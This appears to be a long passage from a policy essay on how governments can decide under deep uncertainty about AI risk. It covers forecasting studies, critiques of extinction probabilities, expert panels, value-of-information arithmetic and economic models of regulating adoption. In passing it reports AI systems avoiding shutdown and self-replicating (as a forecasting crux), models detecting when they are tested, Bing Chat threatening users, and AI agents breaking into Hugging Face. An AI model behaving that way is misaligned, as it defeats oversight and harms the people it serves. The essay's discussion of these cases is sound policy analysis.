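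Rosenberg and colleagues then asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. Suppose a worried participant starts at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring result. If that result would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, its absence must raise her estimate to 29.7 per cent, because the average of the two later estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal her current one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

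One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 per cent. Common topics of debate, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, would narrow it less.

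The answers would make so little difference because the two groups were unsure about different things. The worried group mostly wanted to know whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies being developed or AI systems seizing power, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100 (88 per cent for the worried group and 90 per cent for the sceptics). But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave close estimates of the chance that AI would cause a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the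 sceptics.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed because they made different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. No test of an AI model can show which precedent applies to AI.

A study of 22 hand-picked people is evidence that thoughtful people can understand each other and still disagree by a factor of more than 100, but it can't show how common either view is.

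### How the forecasts have held up

Academic journals published both studies in 2025, the second as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but the forecasts date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show what the participants would think after seeing current models. The institute has since scored the tournament's nearer-term questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reports on 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

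Nearly all forecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three standard benchmarks, the average chance given to the actual outcomes was 9.7 per cent among superforecasters and 24.6 per cent among experts. This counts against the superforecasters, but less than four separate failures would, because a single misjudgement about the pace of AI would make all four forecasts wrong.

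Both groups underestimated some technologies, but they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the formula.

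The institute had hoped to use these scores to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between how accurate people had been about the near future and how worried they were about 2100.

Forecasters have since come to expect a slightly larger impact from AI. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters, in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, despite nine months of rapid progress between the surveys.

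### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* can be set out in four steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that they cannot reasonably reject.
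2. A probability can help to justify a restriction only if it comes from a record of similar cases, from a reliable model, or from forecasters with proven skill at that sort of question.
3. Estimates of extinction from AI have none of these behind them.
4. So governments should not base restrictions on such estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and can use physics to work out how impacts become rarer as size increases. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as similar cases, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. For example, the two groups in the 2023 study chose different comparisons and reached different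 answers.

The authors admit that similarity to past events is a matter of degree, which limits how far their argument goes. Extinction is the extreme case, but an AI-run attack on a power network would resemble earlier cyberattacks in many respects, and researchers can test several of its steps separately. A minister could therefore reject every estimate of extinction and still make good use of estimates for such an attack.

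Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim about proven skill on a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she rates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts will differ on only about one event in 100, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that with a floor of ε, proving that the first forecaster is better takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another. With a floor of 1 per cent, that is 100 million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

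They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias, which seems too strong. An examiner could test a forecaster on rare events alone. If the forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the examiner should suspect that the estimates are too high, because the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, if they were right. The harder problem is that skill at judging plane crashes and dam failures may not carry over to AI.

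Other evidence also suggests that the numbers are fragile. In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered people's estimates by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of 1,000.

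### Three replies

In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but they have no record of similar cases on which to base that estimate either.

Whatever the minister does, she acts as if the risk were above or below some level. Suppose a safety test would cost £10 million and has an even chance of preventing a £10 billion disaster that would otherwise happen. Judged by expected cost, the test is worth requiring if the chance of the disaster is more than 1 in 500. If she doesn't require it, she is acting as if the chance were lower. She has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 500, but she doesn't need a precise estimate.

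Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict others. This principle is reasonable for a ban on releasing open models, which would heavily burden people who have done nothing wrong. It is a much weaker objection to a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents. The principle is also a view about liberty and government, so a voter could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject the principle.

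Another reply is that judgements without a formal basis can still earn trust if the same people's shorter-term forecasts prove accurate. Karger and colleagues built their tournament partly to test this. So far the reply holds for AI capabilities but not for extinction, where accuracy on the shorter-term questions did not indicate whose forecasts to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of capabilities and economic effects, provided the definitions are meaningful. They would even accept the 96 per cent figure from Metaculus, but they think passing exams is too weak a guide to real work to matter for policy. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but those might still show no link between accuracy and long-range views.

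The third reply is that a government can learn something useful from wide disagreement. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, argue that two estimates with the same number can justify different policies, depending partly on how widely reasonable opinions range around it. But deciding how to report that range is difficult.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a way to keep ignorance separate from chance. Imagine a die with a star on one side and three sides you can't see, any of which might also have a star. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and if you chose a single number in between, you would be claiming knowledge you don't have. An adviser on AI could likewise give a minister the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with the evidence. For extinction the range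 would be very wide, but it would at least stop the minister from treating an estimate of 3 per cent as a measurement. She could also see which of her decisions depend on where in the range the true probability lies.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore mostly right about single estimates of extinction risk, and a government should not set policy by multiplying one by the number of lives at stake. This doesn't mean the government should treat the risk as negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were tiny. Englander would add that these policies should also help if the risk is high.

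### What panels of experts add

Governments can also ask experts what the evidence shows, without asking for a numerical estimate. The International AI Safety Report, for example, assesses published research, describes where specialists disagree and identifies where evidence is missing. Its account of the uncertainty about the material barriers to making biological weapons is more useful to a minister than an average of her advisers' guesses, because she can use it to decide what to find out.

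The UN General Assembly established its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February (Minkara, 2026). They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will report every year. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July, and a full report is due in 2027.

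The panel warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, the panel also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. This is the same evidence dilemma, now described by scientists from every region of the world. Their agreement makes it harder for a government to dismiss the problem as one country's worry or one company's marketing.

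The UN's AI panel does not make the evidence stronger, since it draws on much the same research as everyone else. Its forty members come from rival countries and may settle on wording that hides their disagreements, which are often what a minister most needs to see. A yearly report will also miss models that appear between editions, as happened to the first International AI Safety Report when OpenAI announced o3. Some governments may not listen to the panel. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote to appoint it was 117 to 2, with the United States, home to most of the leading developers, voting against.

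*The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (UN Innovation Network) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He may be right, but whether it is worse to act too early or too late is a political judgement that the panel's evidence alone could not settle.

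### When to defer

A minister should mostly defer to specialists on questions where they quickly find out if they are wrong. These include whether a model's instructions for growing cells are correct, whether a test was sound, and how a hacker could steal a model. She might still want a second opinion from someone who doesn't work for the developer.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two deserve some trust. Policymakers should use the median forecast from a large group rather than one famous person's forecast, check it against a simple extrapolation of the trend, and have a plan ready in case progress is faster than both. Judging by the record so far, forecasts are more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

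A policymaker shouldn't defer to anyone's estimate of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, but she can still ask each side what it thinks would happen under a particular policy and what would change its mind. The sides may turn out to be closer than their estimates would lead her to expect. Many sceptics in the 2023 study found their own estimates worryingly high, and one told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A sceptic who thinks that might support the same safety tests as someone who estimates the risk at 20 per cent.

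Questions of value often look like technical ones. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call themselves optimists only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. More expertise would not settle who is using the word correctly, because they differ about how much danger is acceptable.

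An adviser who tells the minister that a model is "safe enough to release" is also combining an estimate of the danger with a view about how much danger the public should bear in return for the benefits. She should ask for the estimate on its own, with the reasons for it, and decide for herself how much danger is acceptable.

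## When information is worth its cost

When a minister asks for more evidence about an AI system, she spends money and delays her decision. Whether the larger laboratory trial described earlier is worth running, for example, depends on what she would do with the result. If she would forbid the release whatever the trial found, she can save the money.

Decision theorists call the benefit of knowing something before choosing the value of information. They calculate it from expected losses, meaning the possible losses averaged according to how likely each one is:

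value of information = expected loss of the best choice now − expected loss when choosing after the information arrives

To calculate the second term, the minister works out her best choice for each result the test might give, then averages the losses from those choices. If she interprets the result correctly, the test's value before subtracting its cost can't be negative, because she can always ignore the result.

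### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. If policymakers restrict an AI system, society loses 10 units of benefit. If they permit it, society loses 100 units if the system is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. If the chance that the system is dangerous is p, the expected loss from permitting it is 100p, so restricting it is better when p is above 10 per cent.

The minister can order a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe ones. Suppose she thinks the chance of danger is 5 per cent. Without the test, she would permit the system, with an expected loss of 5. To see what the test adds, imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe:

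1. The test flags 40 of the dangerous systems and 190 of the safe ones, 230 in all.
2. Of the flagged systems, 40 in 230 are dangerous, or 17.4 per cent. This is above 10 per cent, so she restricts them all, at a cost of 2,300.
3. She permits the other 770. Ten of them are dangerous, and they cost 1,000.
4. The total loss is 3,300, or 3.3 per system. The test is worth 5 − 3.3 = 1.7.

If she starts at 20 per cent, she would restrict the system without a test and lose 10. With the test, out of every 1,000 systems, she loses 3,200 by restricting the 320 that are flagged and 4,000 by releasing the 40 dangerous ones it misses. Her expected loss is 7.2 per system, so the test is worth 2.8. It helps here by letting her release safe systems she would otherwise have restricted, whereas at 5 per cent it helped by catching dangerous ones she would have released.

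If she starts with a 1 per cent probability that a system is dangerous, the test flags 8 dangerous systems and 198 safe ones. Only 3.9 per cent of the flagged systems are dangerous, so she would permit them anyway and the test is worth nothing to her.

| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
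|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Permit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | Permit | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | Either | 10.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 20% | Restrict | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 40% | Restrict | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

The test can change her decision only if one of its results would move her probability across the 10 per cent threshold. If her probability before the test is p, a flag raises it to exactly 10 per cent when 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)) = 0.1, which gives p = 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7 per cent. A clean result lowers it to exactly 10 per cent when 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)) = 0.1, which gives p = 0.08/0.26, or about 31 per cent. If p is outside that range, she would make the same choice whatever the test showed.

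People who disagree about a risk will therefore disagree about whether to investigate it. In the earlier example, the advisers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would see no point in this test, while those who put it at 1 in 20 would pay up to 1.7 for it. The average of their estimates, about 1 in 40 (2.5 per cent), is just below the range in which the test could change the decision, so a minister who used the average would not order the test. But a test that caught 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe ones could change the decision at any probability of catastrophe from about 1.2 to 50 per cent, a range that includes the average.

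Under deep uncertainty, the minister has no agreed value for p to put into the formula. She can still work out the range of values for which a proposed test would matter and check whether her advisers' serious estimates fall inside it.

### Harm during the test, and misplaced trust

The example assumed that nobody was using the system during the test. Suppose instead that it stays on the market, and that a dangerous system causes 20 of its total harm of 100 before the result arrives. For a minister who starts with a 5 per cent probability that the system is dangerous, the expected harm during the test is 0.05 × 20 = 1. Restricting the flagged systems costs 2.3 as before, and the remaining harm from dangerous systems that the test misses adds 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. The total is 4.1, so the value of the test falls from 1.7 to 0.9.

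At 20 per cent the same calculation gives 10.4, which is slightly worse than restricting the system at once without a test. A minister who already leans towards restriction should therefore not leave a system in use while she waits for the test result.

Overestimating the test's accuracy is a bigger problem. Suppose it catches only 30 per cent of dangerous systems, but she trusts it as if it caught 80 per cent. If she starts with a 20 per cent probability of danger, 200 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous. The test flags 60 of these and 160 safe ones, and restricting them costs 2,200. She permits the other 140 dangerous systems, which cost 14,000. Trusting the test therefore raises her expected loss from 10 to 16.2 per system.

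The harm comes from her trust in the test. If she had known the true catch rate, she would have seen that 140 of the 780 cleared systems, or 17.9 per cent, were dangerous, and restricted them all as she had planned, so the test would have done neither good nor harm. Trusting the test would be better than having no test only if it caught at least 64 per cent of dangerous systems.

The mistake matters less to someone who starts at 5 per cent, because she would have permitted the system anyway. Her expected loss rises only from 5 to 5.55. An overrated test does the most damage to a government that would otherwise have been cautious. AI tests are easy to overrate, since some models can detect when they are being tested, and nobody can measure how often a test would catch dangerous systems that do not yet exist.

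### Choosing without probabilities

If the minister's advisers can't agree even roughly on p, she can choose by comparing regrets. Her regret is how much more she loses than she would have lost with the best choice in the same circumstances. If she permits a dangerous system, she loses 100 instead of the 10 she would have lost by restricting it, so her regret is 90. If she restricts a safe system, her regret is 10. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose worst regret is smallest, which here is restriction.

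This answer is the same whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a million. That is useful when people can't agree on the chance, but it also means that evidence that the danger is very unlikely would not change the decision unless it ruled the danger out.

Minimax regret can also count against gathering evidence. Suppose she orders the original test and acts on the result. If the system is dangerous, her expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, which is 18 more than if she had restricted it without testing. That regret is larger than the worst regret from outright restriction, so under this rule she should restrict without testing. The test would have to catch about 89 per cent of dangerous systems for testing to be the better choice under the rule.

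A common objection to minimax regret is that its answer depends on which scenarios the policymaker includes. Suppose a company adds a scenario in which its system leads to a medical treatment, so that restricting the system has a regret of 200. The worst regret from permitting is still 90, so under the rule she should now permit the system. The company only had to show that its scenario was plausible, not that it was likely. Her advisers would then argue about which scenarios are plausible instead of how probable they are, and anyone with a sufficiently extreme scenario could win that argument.

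Climate policy offers a real application. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model and calculated how much people would regret each policy if another model turned out to be right. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that did best on average across the models.

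The reason is that emitting too much was much worse than emitting too little. Overshooting the ideal total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon caused about four times as much regret on average as undershooting it by the same amount, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. But the highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and experts disagree about whether it does. Leaving those models out might well lead to a less strict policy. Rennels and colleagues also note that other rules for choosing a robust policy may rank the options differently.

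A disputed scenario is still useful if the minister runs the comparison with and without it. If her choice changes, the scenario is worth investigating. The climate study does this in part, by tracing the regrets back to assumptions about damage and future growth. However, its policies are fixed at the start and are not revised as new information arrives. Economists who study new technologies have modelled such revisions more directly, and they disagree about whether learning is a reason to slow down.

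### Learning by waiting

People can learn about some dangers without using a technology widely, either through research or because time passes without a disaster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) describes a model in which all learning is of this kind. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage will be proportional to its capabilities, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed students' learning.

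Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. With each year that passes without one, people become more confident that the technology is safe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come after t quiet years is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.05t))

This falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 years and 3.3 per cent after 40. Each sector should switch when

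gain from using the new technology this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In the model, the chance of a disaster starts at 1 per cent a year (0.2 × 0.05), and a disaster would leave half of the sectors using the technology stuck with it. Each stuck sector would suffer damages of between one and five times its output, and these would continue indefinitely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

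If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth can delay full adoption, even though it makes the technology better, because the possible damage also grows faster. When most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up little of their total value. With the model's own numbers, the least dangerous sectors adopt the faster technology after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous sectors wait longer. Faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner when the damage would be smaller than the sector's output.

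Governments should not use these dates as a timetable. The 20 per cent comes from doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and such estimates are unreliable. If the starting chance were 2 per cent, the same formula would give full adoption of the slower-growing technology in about 14 years. The model is more useful as evidence that irreversible damage can justify delay, even for a planner with no special dislike of risk. It also shows that companies would move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

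The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that society learns equally quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. This is plausible for some misuse, because researchers can test whether an unreleased model gives correct instructions for making a toxin. It is less plausible for the effect of chatbots on schoolchildren, because someone has to observe children using them. Acemoglu and Lensman say that if early use helps people learn, it might be better to try the technology in a few sectors first.

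### Learning by deploying

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is to "ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him and models what a government should do if he is partly right. A developer can release its system to everyone at once or beta test it with a limited group first. The test results then inform the decision whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

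A larger group makes an informative result more likely, but each extra user adds less. If κ users are enough to get one for certain, a smaller group of n users gets one with probability (n/κ)^α, where α is less than 1. For example, if κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, the chance is 10 per cent with 100 users and 50 per cent with 2,500. The right size for the group depends on what Guerreiro and colleagues call the information benefit-cost ratio:

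β/(1 − β) × expected later benefit per user, if the system is released only when the results justify it ÷ expected net harm per user now

Here β is the weight on the later period and 1 − β is the weight on the present. When α is 0.5, doubling the ratio makes the ideal test group four times as large, until the group reaches κ. If the system looks beneficial from the start, the government should allow full release without a test.

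A developer would choose too large a test group because it ignores most of the harm to other people and, in this model, is also more optimistic than the public. The usual economic remedy is to tax a developer for the harm it causes, but a tax charged after the harm won't deter a developer that doesn't expect to cause any. The government could adjust a tax in advance to correct for the developer's optimism, but it would have to know what the developer believed, and the developer could lower its tax bill by pretending to be worried.

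Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend two rounds of approval. The regulator first decides whether the system needs a beta test, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release. This produces the best outcome in their model without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. They cite a recent example of a limited release, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

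Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles gave different advice when they first circulated *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They found then that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to achieve the best outcome, and that when testing is cheap, developers should also be liable for harm. Because their recommendations changed with the version of the model, a minister should be cautious about copying either policy exactly.

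The main version of the 2026 model also assumes that withdrawing the system stops the harm. If release is irreversible, the results can't improve any later decision, so β and the benefit-cost ratio are both zero. In that case, a system that looks harmful on balance should not be released even to a small group. A beta test could make sense for a model that runs on the developer's own servers but would be a poor way to learn about an open-weight model.

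The economist Joshua Gans changed Acemoglu and Lensman's model so that people learn about harms only if they adopt the technology. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, he found that learning through use can justify faster adoption when adoption is reversible. Early use gives people the evidence they need to decide whether to continue, which they could not get by waiting.

The earlier invented example shows how the value of a test can depend on whether deployment is reversible. Suppose the minister starts at 20 per cent, and the only way to run the original test is a brief pilot in which a dangerous system causes 4 of its total harm of 100. If she can withdraw a flagged system, her expected loss is 0.8 from harm during the pilot (0.2 × 4), 3.2 from restricting flagged systems and 3.84 from dangerous systems the test misses (0.04 × 96). The total is about 7.8, less than the 10 she would lose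 by restricting the system from the start. But if there is an even chance that she can't withdraw it after the pilot, her expected loss rises to 13.9. The pilot is worth running only if that chance is below about 18 per cent.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

Everyone sees the results of a beta test, but a developer may not share what it learns during development. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that learns privately as it develops a technology and cannot undo what it has developed. The company wants to develop the technology further than the public would. The regulator doesn't know what the company might learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything at all, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

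Under that policy, the company pays a fixed fee to take part and may not go beyond a set limit. Below the limit, it pays no extra tax for continuing, so it has good reason to respond to what it learns. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the public would want it to stop too. At the limit, it must stop, however optimistic it is.

The limit protects the public from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If a technology could cause a rare but extreme accident, each step without one makes the company slightly more confident, just enough to take another step, even though the public would prefer to stop on the same evidence. A tax on each step may not prevent this, and without a hard limit the worst-case losses are unbounded. This is similar to the false reassurance in the invented example, but here the reassurance comes from the absence of accidents.

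A fixed limit could also hold back a safe technology forever. If the regulator can also learn, the best policy is to move the limit as the regulator's own view of the danger changes. The limit should not move just because the company says it has become more confident.

### Combining the two kinds of learning

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where people learn about a technology as a company scales it up and as time passes. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a large launch nor a long wait alone would reveal it. Scaling up could irreversibly spread something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

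One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale in each period. For example, a regulator might allow a system one million users this year and five million next year, but reduce the second figure if evidence of harm appears. The right cap is the level the regulator would choose if she controlled the technology and had only her own information. The company may scale more slowly without a penalty.

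Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, within their model, no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns privately and however much more eager it is than the public. Part of the reason is that a company that gains more from success than the public does, or suffers less from failure, will hold back only when caution is also good for the public. They also prove that, of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may plan around the change instead of obeying the rule.

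The result shows how to design a limit but not how strict to make it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle who should set the limit or how to monitor it. They also judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. This judgement appears in the version of their paper dated 2 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in does not prove that a pause was right in 2023, but it shows how quickly reassurance drawn from a period without significant harm can become outdated.

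| Model | How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not always | Adopt slowly, then speed up |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a limited release | Yes, in the main case | Test on some users, then approve or withdraw |
| Gans | By adopting | Faster adoption can pay if they can | Adoption can be faster because it produces evidence |
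| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | Company learns privately by developing | No | Set a hard limit and move it only as the regulator learns |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | By scaling up and by waiting | No | Cap growth in each period and adjust the cap |

The models lead to different advice mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where evidence comes from and whether people can act on it later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner can wait because evidence arrives anyway, while in Gans's model waiting produces no evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend stricter regulation than Guerreiro and colleagues do, partly because the company in their model can't undo its actions and may know things the regulator doesn't.

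A minister can therefore ask about a particular danger instead of choosing one model for all of AI. If researchers can study the danger before release, as they can with an AI model's knowledge of toxins, she has a good reason to wait for their results. If the danger would appear only in use and the developer can switch the system off, she should prefer a limited release. The hardest case is a danger that appears only in use and nobody can reverse. She could then allow a small step only if she would accept permanent harm from it, and she would need her own evidence before allowing a larger one.

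## The case for governments collecting evidence themselves

A minister who needs evidence about an AI system could wait for scientists and companies to produce it. Several writers argue that she shouldn't, including some who think people exaggerate the dangers of AI. Their arguments fit together as follows:

1. Experts will not reduce the uncertainty enough on their own.
2. The evidence they have produced so far gives a skewed picture.
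3. The people who hold useful information gain little from sharing it, and only a state can make them share it.
4. Officials who do some of the work themselves get evidence that suits their decisions, and they learn skills the government needs.
5. So governments should collect evidence themselves, by running, funding or compelling the work.

None of these writers makes the whole argument, and a government could accept only part of it. A government that accepted only the point about sharing, for example, would need a disclosure law but no testers of its own.

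### Whether experts will settle it alone

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore estimates of extinction risk, but they also want governments to reduce the uncertainty about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that this goal "should not be left to experts". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, so their argument doesn't depend on thinking a catastrophe likely. They recommend that policymakers:

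- fund research on what happens after a model gains a capability, such as how criminals actually use AI, about which they find a "striking dearth of knowledge";
- pay for reviews of the evidence, and for joint studies by researchers who hold opposing views;
- monitor how people use AI and how it fails, with evidence-seeking policies where research grants are not enough;
- tell researchers which kinds of evidence would help, as officials did when they asked about the marginal risk of open-weight models;
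- count the effect on evidence as a cost or benefit of every AI policy.

Open-weight models show how that last recommendation could work. Releasing a model's parameters lets more researchers study its risks, but keeping the model on the developer's servers makes it easier to monitor its use. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

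More evidence might not bring experts together. In the 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts, learning the answer to one of the best questions they could find would have narrowed the gap between them by only about 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't show that government funding would do better, and on extinction it probably wouldn't. But a minister doesn't need experts to agree on extinction if she can narrow a dispute that affects her decision. A larger laboratory trial would help narrow her advisers' dispute about novices and pathogens. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, so a scientist choosing her own projects has little reason to run one.

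Governments set up both of the main bodies that assess the evidence on AI, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, although scientists could organise such assessments themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the lack of a single body able to form an expert consensus as one of the things that make AI hard to regulate. The study examines what US agencies receive instead, using 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. People usually comment because they want something from a rule, so an agency that relied on comments would see the evidence that interested parties had chosen to cite, and might never hear about a question that none of them cared about.

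### How far the skew affects governments too

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a government relying on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems. They blame several biases, but government research would correct only some of them.

One problem with relying on companies for evidence is that they can choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the technical and managerial choices that led to them, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes. A government could have required such a report. Government testers may also withhold findings, for security or political reasons, but their motives will differ from a company's.

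Researchers also study what they can easily measure. For example, a developer can train a model not to insult a group of people and check that the training worked, but the model may still associate the group with bad things in ways that are harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a review of tests meant to measure AI systems' harmlessness, which found that many of the tests mostly reflected the systems' general capability.

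Government scientists have the resources to measure AI systems on a larger scale than other researchers, though their instruments are no better. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) describes the 2018 Gender Shades project, which found that face-analysis products from five companies worked inconsistently across genders and skin types. The following year NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a study of more than a hundred face recognition systems, with 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Gender Shades had itself built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so government and outside researchers had helped each other.

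Evidence also lags behind dangers that have no precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successes had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. The example is a good reason not to rely on a clean record, but it doesn't favour government research, because the shuttle belonged to a government agency.

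AI research is also biased because the people who do it come from a handful of countries. Western work on fairness tends to focus on race and gender, while India also has caste, more religious conflict than Western countries and 22 official languages. An Indian institute could correct for that narrow focus in India, but a British one probably wouldn't.

The charge that industry money biases research is more serious. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of computer science academics had worked for big technology companies or received money from them. They also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers mostly appealed to the performance of systems and seldom to users' rights or ethics. They conclude that the field may be inclined to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms.

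These findings show where researchers' money comes from and what they care about, but not that their results are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a different distortion, in which safety researchers concentrate on dangerous capabilities and neglect what people do with them. Both complaints could be true, for example if the field produced many papers on improving models, some on whether a model knows how to make a toxin, and hardly any on whether poisoners use chatbots.

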